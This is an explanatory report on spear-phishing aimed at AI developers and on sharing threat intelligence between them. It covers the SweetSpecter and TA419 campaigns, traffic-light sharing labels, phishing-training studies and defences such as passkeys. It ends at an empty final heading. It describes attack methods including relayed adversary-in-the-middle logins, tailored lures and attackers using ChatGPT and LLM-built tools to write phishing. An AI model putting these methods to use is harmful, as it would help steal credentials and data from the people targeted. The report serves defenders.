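# Spear-phishing against AI developers and the sharing of threat intelligence between them

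## What spear-phishing and threat intelligence are, and why AI developers are targets

Spear-phishing is sending a deceptive message written for a particular person or small group, usually to steal a login or install malicious software. Its targets include the staff of AI developers, the companies that train frontier AI models. In March 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said that when attackers spear-phished its employees, it had shared "tradecraft with other AI labs", meaning the attackers' methods. These labs compete with OpenAI for customers, researchers and investment. Why would a company help its rivals against an attacker, and does the help stop any attacks?

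The usual argument for sharing threat intelligence is older than the AI industry. In *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Johnson, Badger and colleagues (2016) borrow a phrase from the security specialist Tony Sager to say that sharing allows "one organization's detection to become another's prevention". They add that firms in one industry often face attackers who use the same methods against the same kinds of systems. Whether this argument holds for a handful of AI developers depends on what the attackers want and what one company can usefully tell another.

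### From social engineering to spear-phishing

Social engineering means getting access by deceiving a person rather than by breaking a technical control. NIST's glossary entry for *social engineering* gives several definitions. The narrowest covers only tricking someone into revealing information such as a password, while the widest also covers committing fraud or getting unauthorised access by gaining the victim's trust.

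Phishing is social engineering by electronic message. Most of the definitions in NIST's *phishing* concern information that the victim hands over, often on a counterfeit login page. In adversary-in-the-middle phishing, a more elaborate version, the fake page relays whatever the victim types to the real service and steals the resulting logged-in session, so a one-time code from the victim's phone gives little protection. *Phishing* (2020), an entry in the ATT&CK catalogue from the US research non-profit MITRE, defines the term more widely to include attachments that run malicious code, messages on social media, and emails that ask the victim to telephone a number where someone talks them through installing remote-control software.

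A spear-phishing email is tailored to its target. In an invented example, a mass phishing email goes to two million addresses: "Your mailbox is almost full. Click here to keep your account." A spear-phishing email goes to one engineer, Priya, the morning after she presents a project called Heron at a workshop: "Great talk yesterday. Two of the Heron figures on slide 9 don't match the draft. Could you look at my comments before Thursday?" Both emails link to a fake login page. The attacker spent perhaps an hour reading to write the second one. Unlike the mass email, which a spam filter has processed thousands of times, it has no earlier copies for the filter to match.

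MITRE's definition of spear-phishing allows the target to be a person, a company or a whole industry. Sharing threat intelligence matters most when the target is an industry. An attacker targeting AI developers may write to an employee at one company this week and to her counterpart at a rival next week, so a warning from the first company could reach the second in time.

### What one employee's account is worth

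OpenAI's April 2026 cyber plan covers unauthorised access to "models, data, and systems", according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). People outside the companies worry mostly about states. When OpenAI disclosed an earlier phishing attempt by a suspected China-based group, Fortune (2024) reported that the disclosure had revived concern about Chinese theft of sensitive information from leading US AI companies.

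The largest prize is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them has the model, can run it without the developer's monitoring, and can train it further to strip out its safeguards. (A competitor can also imitate a model by training its own on the outputs at scale, against the developer's terms. This is adversarial distillation, and it needs no employee's login.)

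Research and training methods are probably easier to take because they are in documents, code and chat channels that many employees read every day. A rival who learns which experiments failed can avoid repeating them. Theft of customer data could expose the contracts, source code and medical questions that people and businesses paste into these systems. Some support and engineering staff may need to see part of that material to do their work.

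An intruder may also want the account as a foothold, even if they take nothing at first. If they control Priya's mailbox, they can write to her colleagues from her real address, which makes the next deception much easier. Controlling her computer would let them do more. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), the malware in the campaign that Fortune reported would have let the attackers run commands, take screenshots and copy data out if anyone had received and opened the attachment.

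One login rarely gives access to all of this. AI developers publish little about which employees can reach what, so outsiders have to infer it from large software companies, which usually grant access by job. A support agent sees some customer conversations but no training code. A researcher reads internal papers but may not have permission to download a released model's weights, and those files are so large that copying them out takes time and produces traffic a security team could notice. An attacker who wants the weights will therefore probably need several steps after the first successful email, such as taking over a second account, stealing a key, or reaching a machine with the right permissions. Each step leaves traces that defenders can use to produce threat intelligence.

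### Indicators, tradecraft and attribution

Suppose Priya distrusts the message and forwards it to her security team. Within an hour the team has the sender's address, the subject line, the domain name of the fake login page and the IP address (the numerical network address) of the server behind it. These traces of an attack are called indicators. A security team at another company can load them into a mail filter almost at once to catch similar messages, and can search old logs for them to find intrusions that have already happened.

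Johnson and colleagues would not yet call that list threat intelligence, a term they reserve for information that somebody has analysed, combined or explained well enough to support a decision. In everyday usage, the term covers any information about attackers and their methods that a defender can act on, from a single address to a forty-page report. The stricter definition is still useful because someone who receives a list of two hundred domains with no explanation has to work out which of them matter.

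Tradecraft is the pattern of behaviour that produces the traces. Security specialists describe it as tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), ordered from most general to most specific. In the Heron case, the tactic is to get in by deceiving staff. The technique is to pose as a workshop attendee with comments on a talk. The procedure is to read the programme, wait one night, write to the work address, and try the personal address two days later. A filter can't use this description directly, so somebody at the receiving company has to turn it into a detection rule or a warning to everyone who is about to speak at a workshop.

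Attribution, which means identifying the threat actor (the person or group behind an attack), is the least certain part of threat intelligence. OpenAI wrote of a "suspected China-based adversary" and based the link to China on an assessment by a "credible source" that it did not name. Security firms also use different names for the same group, so reports that seem to describe two attackers may describe one. Attribution does little to block a particular email, but it can suggest what the attacker is after and who might be targeted next. A confident but mistaken attribution will lead defenders to protect the wrong things.

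The Pyramid of Pain, which SecurityWeek dates to 2013, is the security analyst David Bianco's standard guide to how long each kind of threat information stays useful once an attacker changes something. *The Pyramid of Pain* (Bianco, 2014) ranks what a defender can detect by how much trouble losing it causes the attacker. File hashes are at the bottom. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. It identifies the file very reliably, but changing a single byte produces a different hash, so Bianco rates hashes as probably the least useful indicators. IP addresses are hardly better, because an attacker can switch them through a VPN or an open proxy. A domain name is slightly harder to change, since somebody has to register it and usually pay a fee.

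The next level up is the traces that an attacker's software leaves on a machine or in network traffic, such as a misspelt browser name that no genuine browser would send. Tools are the level above that. Bianco describes a response team that met the same tool for over a year while the attackers kept changing how it communicated. The team eventually noticed that the part of the tool that sent the signal keeping the connection open never changed. Detecting that signal made the tool useless, and the attackers had to find, test and learn another. Tradecraft is at the top because it reflects how the attackers were trained, and retraining is harder than buying a domain.

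In the Heron case, a rival who receives only the domain name is protected until the attacker registers a new one, possibly the same afternoon. A rival who learns about the workshop trick can expect that knowledge to stay useful for longer. The pyramid also ranks how hard each kind of information is to obtain, and tradecraft is the hardest, because a team may need several incidents before it sees the pattern. Sharing tradecraft is therefore worthwhile, since it saves the recipient most of that work.

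Bianco was arguing from experience, and his slides contain no measurements of how much effort a change takes an attacker. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024), which describes a method for building detections that attackers find hard to evade, keeps his premise that detection higher up the pyramid makes attackers work harder. AI could weaken that premise. Changes at the top are hard largely because people have to change their habits, and an attacker who hands part of the work to a model has fewer habits to change. The evidence so far is modest and comes from an AI developer. In one case of phishing and scripting, OpenAI reported that the attackers it cut off had gained more fluent language, faster routine code and quicker adjustments when something failed, but no capability beyond well-documented public techniques. Such gains make the already easy changes at the bottom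 of the pyramid even easier. They also remove the clumsy phrasing that used to give many phishing emails away.

### Marking how far a warning may travel

A warning can do harm if attackers see it. If the Heron attacker learns which detail exposed the message, they will leave that detail out of the next one. Johnson and colleagues call this threat shifting, in which attackers change their timing, target or method in response to a defence. They also warn that shared logs may reveal what the sender is able to detect. Senders therefore want some control over who recipients share the information with.

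The common tool is the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels maintained by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association. The *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes the current version.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals in the original meeting or exchange |
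| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People inside the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider community, but not through public channels; unless the sender defines it otherwise, "community" means people who work in cyber defence |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

For competitors, the most important distinction is between AMBER and GREEN. If a security firm sends an AI developer a warning marked AMBER, the developer may not forward it to a rival unless the rival is a client of its security services and needs to know. If the warning is marked GREEN, the developer may share it with every other developer in the field. A recipient who thinks a label is too restrictive can ask the sender for permission to share the information more widely. The labels are not legally binding and do not override legal duties, so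 the system depends on trust, and a company that ignores a label may not be sent the next warning.

Some senders would prefer not to be named. Anonymity lowers the risk to a company's reputation and may persuade it to share more. But Johnson and colleagues point out that recipients have less confidence in an unknown source and cannot tell whether two matching reports come from two victims or from the same one twice.

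Many industries collect and pass on warnings through an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC. According to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*, the idea came from a US presidential directive of May 1998, after which the federal government asked each critical infrastructure sector to set up its own body for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities. The first ISAC appeared in 1999. ISACs are typically non-profits founded by the owners and operators of the infrastructure, and most take incident reports around the clock. Their National Council now has 28 member organisations. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, an ordinary member may not pass AMBER information to fellow members, but the ISAC's management may do so if the sender addressed the warning to the ISAC. The management must ask the sender before passing on AMBER+STRICT information.

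The leading US developers have their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Its executive director, Meserole (2026), described it to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 as an industry-supported non-profit with six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the FMF's *FMF Information Sharing*, the members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern that are "unique to frontier AI". The agreement would seem to cover a phishing campaign aimed at a model's weights, but might not cover one aimed at a developer's payroll.

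### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often use "information sharing" for three activities with different purposes and audiences. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides prepared for a NIST workshop in May 2026, distinguishes them.

Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, for learning and prevention. Incident reporting is formal notice to a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. It goes one way, normally from company to regulator, within a fixed period after the incident, to allow oversight of the field. Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, and it begins as soon as someone identifies the problem.

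If Priya had typed her password into the fake page, response, sharing and reporting might all have followed. In response, her company would have locked the account, ended its open sessions and checked what the intruder had touched. It might have shared the domain and the workshop trick with other developers. If the break-in qualified as a reportable incident under the law where the company operates, it would also have had to report it formally to an authority. That report might not have reached any other developer, and warning other developers would not have met the legal duty to report.

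Confusion between the two kinds of message usually arises because government can receive either. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), in an issue brief of the same month, counts a voluntary briefing to an agency as information sharing. In such a briefing, a developer might informally describe a new threat or early test results, on terms that both sides have agreed. The slides warn against designing sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting obligations, since a company will send fewer warnings if its lawyers think each one could become a regulatory filing. They also warn against treating a reporting mandate as a substitute for the ability to respond. The FMF itself works only on voluntary sharing.

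## Campaigns known to have targeted AI developers and the people around them

The best-documented attempt to spear-phish an AI developer's staff targeted OpenAI, which learned of it from a tip. In May 2024, what OpenAI calls "a credible source" told the company that an outside security team had seen attackers send malicious attachments to some OpenAI employees. OpenAI published its account of the group, SweetSpecter, that October. Less is publicly documented about other campaigns, and much of what is documented concerns people around the developers, such as policy analysts, customers and suppliers.

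### SweetSpecter's request for help

The sender used a free email account and posed as a ChatGPT user. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) reports that the sender claimed to have run into trouble with an AI tool at work and to have put the details in an attached file. *Security Brief*, a report on the same activity by the security firm Proofpoint, also notes the sender's interest in reaching "technical personnel".

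The attackers tailored these emails only lightly compared with the invented Heron email, which took an hour of reading about one engineer. Any OpenAI employee could plausibly hear from a ChatGPT user, so the attackers could send much the same text to all of them. They probably didn't need inside knowledge to get the addresses, since Proofpoint found that almost all the addresses the group wrote to in its campaigns appeared to be public.

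The attachment was a compressed file called "some problems", which contained a Windows shortcut. Opening the shortcut would have displayed a document listing ChatGPT error messages, much like the one described in the email, while installing SugarGh0st in the background. SugarGh0st is a remote-access trojan (malware that gives an outsider control of a computer), customised from an older program that Chinese-speaking attackers typically use. Proofpoint did not consider the malware or its delivery technically sophisticated.

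After the tip, OpenAI's security team contacted the employees it believed the group had targeted and found that existing controls had kept the emails out of their corporate accounts. The tip also concerned emails to personal accounts, but OpenAI gives no finding about those. Later in the same document, it claims more broadly that its security mechanisms blocked the emails "before they reached employee inboxes". The claim about corporate accounts alone is easier to believe, because a company's mail filter does not normally process messages sent to an employee's private address. If anything stopped those messages, it was probably the private email provider or the employee's own suspicion. OpenAI does describe the episode as "failed attempts to compromise employee accounts", and its team may well have asked each person about their personal mail, but it does not report any answers.

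According to OpenAI, controls already in place, rather than the tip, stopped the phishing emails sent to corporate accounts. The tip alerted the company that someone was targeting particular employees and gave investigators a lead.

While studying the infrastructure behind the campaign, investigators found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts using the same infrastructure, and OpenAI banned them. Because the attackers had used OpenAI's own service, the company could read their requests, and it lists twelve examples. Several are reconnaissance questions about weaknesses in various applications, about content management systems popular abroad, and about finding machines that still ran a vulnerable version of Log4j, a widely used logging component. One request was for help breaking into a car manufacturer's infrastructure, and others concerned code for sending text messages automatically.

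Only two of the twelve examples concern deception. In one, the user asked which themes would interest government employees and which attachment names would avoid being blocked. In the other, the user wanted variations on a job recruitment message. None of the examples mentions OpenAI staff or a support request, so there is no public sign that the attackers used ChatGPT to write the email they sent to OpenAI. OpenAI judged that its models did not appear to have given the attackers any new capability.

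### What Proofpoint saw of the same attack

Dark Reading's *US AI Experts Targeted in SugarGh0st RAT Campaign* (2024) dates Proofpoint's report to 16 May 2024, almost five months before OpenAI commented publicly. Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets, all of whom appeared to have a direct connection to one leading US AI organisation, which it did not name. But the malware, the attachment's name and the month all match OpenAI's account. ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*, which covers a later Proofpoint report, also lists OpenAI employees among the people SweetSpecter targeted.

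Proofpoint opens by saying that the campaign targeted organisations in academia, private industry and government service, which is hard to reconcile with the targets being a handful of people tied to a single company. Some of them may have worked elsewhere while collaborating with OpenAI, or the opening line may also cover other emails. Proofpoint had also seen the same malware in campaigns against a US telecommunications company, an international media organisation and a South Asian government body. OpenAI was therefore one of several targets for this group, though it said it knew of no earlier public report of SweetSpecter targeting a US AI company.

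The technical findings are a small example of Bianco's pyramid. The attackers had moved their control server to a new domain since Cisco Talos, the threat research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, described SugarGh0st in November 2023, but their shortcut file was nearly identical to the ones Talos had published. Blocking only the old domains would have missed the new server, but a rule matching the shortcut's recurring features would have had a good chance of catching the email. Proofpoint published the new indicators, with detection signatures, eight days after the date it lists for first observing them, and any rival developer could have loaded them that day without OpenAI's involvement.

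Proofpoint was cautious about the attackers' identity. Talos had suggested that the operators used Chinese, and Proofpoint found the same traces of the language in earlier campaigns, but it had no further intelligence to strengthen the attribution. It gave the group a name beginning with "UNK_", the prefix it uses for clusters of activity it has not yet observed enough to number. Proofpoint thought the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, judging by the AI-themed lure, the choice of targets and their small number, but it could not tie the campaign to a specific state objective with high confidence.

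Other descriptions went further. Axios wrote of a "Chinese-speaking hacking group", Dark Reading of a "likely Chinese threat actor", and OpenAI suspected that the group was based in China. These are separate claims about language, nationality and location, and none of them establishes that a government ordered the attack. OpenAI may have known more by October than Proofpoint did in May, but it published no further evidence on this. *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024) noted that China's government had repeatedly denied US allegations of cyberattacks by organisations in the country.

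Proofpoint also pointed to a Reuters report of 8 May 2024 on US plans to limit Chinese access to generative AI. Proofpoint first observed the attack files that same day, so the report can hardly have prompted the campaign, though the underlying policy might have, since it had been developing for longer.

It is unclear who sent OpenAI the tip. Proofpoint is an obvious candidate because OpenAI credits it for an image of the email, but the credit doesn't establish that Proofpoint sent the tip. The source matters because if Proofpoint supplied both the warning and the assessment of who SweetSpecter was, the two published accounts rest largely on one set of observations. Proofpoint also thanks a security team at Yahoo, which runs a large consumer email service and could have seen messages to the employees' personal accounts, though neither company says that it did.

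### TA419 and the borrowed identities

The next well-described campaign used an AI developer's name but is not reported to have targeted its staff. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility*, released on 1 October 2026, describes how a group that the firm calls TA419 tried to steal logins from US experts on AI policy. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* calls Proofpoint's report the first public one on the group, which has been writing to staff at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan since at least April 2025.

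In February 2026, TA419 emailed an AI policy analyst at a US think tank, posing as a senior Anthropic employee. The subject line was "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude", according to Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts*. The US military's use of Anthropic's Claude models was highly controversial at the time, so an analyst in the field would have had good reason to welcome a message from inside the company.

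From 8 July the group sent messages posing as Lynne Parker, who used to help lead the White House's science and technology policy office, and later as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist who works on foreign policy. The messages invited recipients to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to contribute to a Senate committee's report on AI export controls and supply chains.

These first emails were flattering letters with no web address or attachment for a mail filter to examine, and the recipient only had to decide whether to answer. Anyone who replied received a shortened link to "additional information" in the same conversation. The link led through several redirects to a counterfeit page for OneDrive, Microsoft's file-sharing service.

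The attackers used adversary-in-the-middle phishing, with a fake browser window drawn inside the page to collect the victim's Microsoft login. Their software also accepted the "Keep me signed in" option for the victim, which makes a stolen session last longer. ITPro reports that Proofpoint recommended passkeys, which will not work on a look-alike site, and told individuals to check unexpected approaches through another channel.

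*Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal e-mails from AI experts*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, identifies one target as Alex Engler, a former White House official who now heads a centre on media, technology and democracy at Penn. The email from "Parker" struck him as "slightly, nebulously off", and he asked others in the field about it before concluding that the sender was an impostor. Parker said that Engler was one of two people who had received suspicious messages in her name in early July. Proofpoint said there were fewer than ten targets, who worked for a handful of organisations.

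Nobody has said publicly whether TA419 got into an account. Proofpoint did not identify victims or say whether the attackers had compromised anyone, according to *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026). More is known about the SweetSpecter case, because OpenAI contacted its targeted employees and published some of its findings.

Proofpoint based the attribution on the group's malware, its internet infrastructure and its choice of targets, which fit Chinese intelligence priorities. Other governments also want to know about US export controls, which weakens the choice of targets as evidence. Proofpoint calls the group "China-aligned" but, as Otto points out, does not directly link the activity to the Chinese government. The group's numbered name implies that Proofpoint has observed more of TA419 than it had of SweetSpecter in 2024. Proofpoint told Reuters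 that the targeting suggested an interest in US policymaking "rather than technology theft alone".

Phishing against a think tank matters to AI developers because analysts who work on AI policy correspond with them. An intruder in an analyst's mailbox could read that correspondence and then write to the developer from a real and familiar address. There is no report that TA419 tried this. A developer may also see little of an attack that uses its name. The February email went from the attackers to a think tank and probably did not pass through Anthropic's systems, so Anthropic would have learned of it only if the recipient or a security firm had warned it.

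Ordinary mass phishing also commonly uses AI developers' names, and should be distinguished from these cases. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes a campaign of 20 to 22 April 2026 in which emails from "Anthropic Teams" and "Anthropic PBC" told recipients that their Claude accounts had broken the usage rules and needed immediate action. The emails reached people at more than 2,000 organisations, 62% of them in the United States. The senders wanted the logins of people who might use Claude, and there is no indication that they were after Anthropic's research or model weights. If a count of "AI-related phishing" included both this campaign and TA419's, this campaign would make up almost all of it.

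### Job applicants and suppliers

Some people try to get an account at an AI developer by applying for a job there. In the filing for its 2026 share offering, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more of them. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes this sentence and includes Anthropic's warning that state-backed actors and competitors could also pressure staff after they join.

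A fake applicant who gets hired does not need a counterfeit login page, because the company issues them a real account and a laptop. Mail filters and passkeys do not prevent this. The deception is still social engineering, and developers could in principle share its traces with each other, such as a reused photograph, a shared delivery address or the same CV under two names. However, warning a rival about a named job applicant raises legal problems that warning it about a domain does not.

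Anthropic's sentence about applicants describes something that has happened, while most risk warnings concern what might happen. Anthropic does not say how many applicants there were, when they applied, who they were working for or whether any of them got a job. A company selling shares also has reason to list every risk it can think of, since investors may sue over one that it left out, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) puts the risk section at about 94 pages. Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month while it strengthened protection against theft of its weights, but nothing in the reporting connects that delay to an applicant or to a phishing attack.

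Attackers can also get in through suppliers, and one confirmed but limited case involved OpenAI. In November 2025 Mixpanel, a web analytics company that OpenAI used on the website for its developer platform, detected a campaign of phishing by text message, and an attacker exported data from part of Mixpanel's systems. In a notice to customers, *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the data included names and email addresses of some people with accounts on the platform, but no chats, passwords or access keys, and that nobody had breached OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and told customers to watch for phishing that used the stolen details.

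The attackers in that case did not reach any model weights. The stolen data would be most useful for writing more deceptive messages, since someone posing as OpenAI could use a list of people known to build software on its platform. The case also shows the limits of an AI developer's own precautions, because the data would still have been stolen even if OpenAI's staff had ignored every suspicious message they received.

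### What a tailored message costs now

SweetSpecter and TA419 each wrote to fewer than ten people, few enough for an attacker to write each email by hand. Language models are more useful to an attacker who wants to send individually researched emails to several hundred people.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that divided 101 volunteers into four groups and counted how many in each clicked a link in a phishing email. In the group that received generic emails, 12% clicked. In the group that received emails human experts had written for each recipient, 54% clicked. The rate was also 54% for emails from a tool the researchers had built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which searched the web for information about each person and wrote the email without human help. When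 a human checked and corrected the tool's work, 56% clicked.

Each group had only about 25 people, so the two-point difference between 54% and 56% is not meaningful, and even the equality between the tool and the experts is only approximate. The gap between tailored and generic emails is too wide to attribute to the small sample. The trial therefore suggests that tailoring makes people click and that a machine could already tailor emails about as well as an expert. The researchers also estimated that automation could make phishing up to fifty times as profitable when the list of targets is long. That figure comes from an economic model and applies to criminals who want money, not to a state that wants access to one researcher's account.

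The models used in the trial are two years old, and current ones are much more capable, so a good phishing email presumably costs even less to produce now. The click rates are harder to apply to an AI developer, because the volunteers were not security-conscious engineers behind a corporate mail filter. After clicking, a victim also still has to enter a password or open a file. TA419 converses with its targets before sending a link, which used to take a person's time, but a model could probably do it with many targets at once. If attackers start to work that way, campaigns against AI developers could be larger than the two that Proofpoint described.

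### Attempts that nobody noticed or published

Every case in this section is public because someone noticed it and then disclosed it, by choice or for a legal reason. Campaigns that went unnoticed or undisclosed are missing, and successful ones are probably the most likely to be missing.

A successful attack can be hard to notice. When an adversary-in-the-middle page relays a login, Microsoft's servers receive the right password and a valid code, and the victim sees a sign-in that seems to have worked. A false applicant who is hired and does the job competently looks like any other employee. Attacks on personal email accounts are even harder for an employer to notice, because it has no logs to search and must rely on what its staff remember and are willing to mention.

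Publication can also come late. TA419 had been active for about a year and a half before the first public report on it, and the email sent in the name of an Anthropic employee was more than seven months old by then. OpenAI waited almost five months to describe an attack that it says failed. A developer that had lost control of an account would have stronger reasons to wait, such as concern for its customers and share price, or an ongoing investigation. Security firms also miss some attacks, since they see mainly the email and network traffic of organisations that use their products, and publishing a discovery also advertises those products.

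No theft of model weights through spear-phishing has been publicly confirmed, but this is weak evidence that none has happened. It is somewhat better evidence against a large and careless theft, because weights copied by criminals would probably turn up for sale or online, whereas a state could keep quiet. Without a count of attempts from even one developer, nobody outside the companies can work out what share of them fail.

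## How a developer detects, blocks and contains a targeted attack

The invented email about Priya's Heron slides has to get past several defences before it can harm her company. A mail filter may stop it, and if not, Priya may distrust it. If she doesn't, the attacker may still fail to log in as her, her laptop may block the download, and the systems that hold the model weights may refuse access to an intruder who controls her account. Security specialists call this defence in depth. Each layer misses some attacks, and the company relies on the other layers to stop them.

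### The mail filter and the sender's address

A mail filter compares each incoming message with what it has processed before, such as known malicious links and attachments or wording from earlier campaigns. It copes well with mass phishing. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes an accidental test at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system that was sending its staff simulated phishing emails. The security team had to set Microsoft's filter to let these emails through. In two of the months, the team misconfigured this exception for one group of recipients, and the filter quarantined nearly all of the simulated emails sent to that group. This result may not apply to the Heron email, which nobody has sent before, because the hospital took its emails from a commercial library of templates that the filter may well have recognised.

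Sender authentication checks whether a message comes from the domain in its address. The owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail and a key for verifying its signatures. A DMARC record specifies whether the receiving system should deliver, quarantine or reject a message that fails these checks. These checks make it hard to forge an email from Priya's manager at the company's real domain, but the records are easy to neglect. In *The Defender’s Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, writes that he asked ChatGPT to assess his personal website and learned that he had never set the records that stop other people from sending email in his name.

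Authentication proves only that the sender controls the domain. An attacker who registers a look-alike domain can publish valid authentication records for it. A message from a free email account, like the ones SweetSpecter sent to OpenAI's staff, passes because it comes from that provider. An email from a colleague's hijacked mailbox also passes. The Heron attacker's second attempt, to Priya's personal address, never reaches the company's filter.

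### Twenty recipients and one click

Suppose an attacker writes to n people, and each clicks the link with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that nobody clicks is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one person clicks is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Even if staff are careful enough to ignore 19 lures out of 20 (p = 5%), an attacker who writes to 20 of them has a chance of 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, of getting at least one click.

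Real clicks are not independent, because when all 20 people receive the same text, a good text raises everyone's chance of clicking. Suppose the lure is equally likely to be hopeless, so that nobody clicks, or good, so that each person clicks with probability 10%. The average click rate is still 5%, but the chance of at least one click drops to about 44%, and when the lure works it usually catches more than one person. Also, if the third person to open the email reports it and the security team alerts the other 17 within minutes, those 17 are much less likely to click. An attacker can avoid this by sending all the emails at once. The formula is therefore only a rough guide, but neither correction lowers the risk enough for a company to depend on everybody's judgement.

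Companies try to lower p by training their staff. In 2023, UC San Diego Health sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees in eight monthly rounds, and Ho and colleagues analysed the results. The hospital had randomly assigned the employees to five groups of roughly 3,950. In four groups, anyone who clicked a simulated link saw training material, either a static page or an interactive exercise, with either general advice or advice about the email they had just clicked on. Those who clicked in the control group saw only an error page. The emails used ten different lures, and the researchers' statistical model accounted for which lure each person had received and how often they had clicked before.

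Training helped only slightly. Employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, a relative reduction of 9.5%. For the 20 recipients above, the same relative reduction would lower p from 5% to about 4.5% and the chance of at least one click from 64% to 60%. The choice of lure mattered far more. An email about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about a change in vacation policy fooled 30.8%. The hospital's compulsory annual security course made no detectable difference, since people who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it a year earlier. By the end of the eight months, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

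The training has a small effect partly because few employees read the material. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click a phishing link later, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Those who completed several static sessions were more likely to click.

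The study covers one hospital system and measures only clicks, not how many people would have gone on to type a password. Engineers at an AI developer might do better than hospital staff, but a state-backed attacker would write better lures than the stock templates used in the study. Ho and colleagues also cite other randomised workplace studies, one with 14,000 employees, that found little or no benefit from this kind of training. They conclude that an organisation with limited money would probably do better to spend it on technical protection, such as hardware login keys or password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site.

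Training may still get more people to report suspicious messages, which the study did not measure. If 20 people receive the same email and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 88%, and one report is enough to protect the others. The Heron attacker targeted only Priya, so no colleague can report the attack for her.

### Why a passkey stops a relayed login

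Suppose Priya clicks a phishing link and lands on an adversary-in-the-middle page, which relays her password to the real login service. The real service requires a one-time code, so the fake page prompts her for one and relays it before it expires. The real service then returns a session cookie, a small piece of data that keeps a browser logged in, and the attacker captures it.

A one-time code does not help here because Priya can type it into the wrong website, just as she can a password, and it works for whoever submits it. The code proves only that she has her phone at that moment.

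A passkey ties the login to the website. When Priya sets one up, her device generates a pair of cryptographic keys. It gives the public key to the real site and stores the private key under that site's domain name. At each login, the site sends a random challenge, which the device signs together with the domain the browser is connected to. On a look-alike site, the device finds no key for that domain, so it can't sign the challenge. Even if the attacker obtained a signature, it would cover the wrong domain and the real site would reject it. The login therefore fails even if Priya believes the fake site is real. Hardware security keys, which plug into a computer, can work the same way.

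The clearest public example dates from July 2022, when attackers sent text messages to employees of several companies. Cloudflare (2022), an internet infrastructure and security company, reported that at least 76 of its employees received texts on their personal and work phones in less than a minute. Some of their relatives received them too. The texts linked to a copy of Cloudflare's login page at a convincing domain. The attackers had registered it less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring of look-alike domains to find it.

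Three Cloudflare employees entered their passwords on the phishing page. The page immediately sent the passwords to the attackers and then prompted the employees for a one-time code, but Cloudflare doesn't use such codes. Its employees log in with hardware keys, and its records show that the attackers submitted correct passwords but could not log in without the keys. Around the same time, a very similar attack compromised Twilio, a communications company.

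Three out of 76 is about 4%, close to the 5% in the calculation above, and this was at a company that sells security products. The comparison with Twilio is weak evidence that the keys stopped the attackers, since the two companies may have differed in more than their login systems, and Cloudflare's account also serves as advertising. The rejected attempts with correct passwords are much better evidence.

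Attackers can get around passkeys in several other ways. Passkeys protect the login, but the session cookie that follows may work for anyone who copies it, so malware on Priya's laptop can steal the cookie after she logs in. Companies also need a way to let people back in when they lose their phones or keys, and an attacker who phones the help desk posing as Priya may persuade someone to register a new key. If the login service still accepts one-time codes as a fallback, the attacker can use the fake page to collect one. Her employer also can't require passkeys on her personal accounts, where she may have kept something that helps an attacker impersonate her.

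### The laptop

The attackers who texted Cloudflare's staff wanted control of their computers as well as their passwords. Anyone who completed the fake login would have received a download containing AnyDesk, a legitimate remote-access program. Cloudflare believes its security software would have blocked the installation, but no employee got far enough to test this.

Anthropic's rule is stricter. Its employees' devices can run only software that the company has approved in advance, according to its *Risk Report* (February 2026). This should block an unfamiliar program like SugarGh0st however it reaches the laptop. Only devices that Anthropic manages and has explicitly approved can log in to systems containing model weights, so an attacker who stole Priya's login couldn't use it to reach those systems from their own computer.

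The approved list does not stop an attacker from exploiting a flaw in a program on it. The check on devices no longer helps once an intruder is working through Priya's laptop, because that laptop is approved.

### From one account to the model weights

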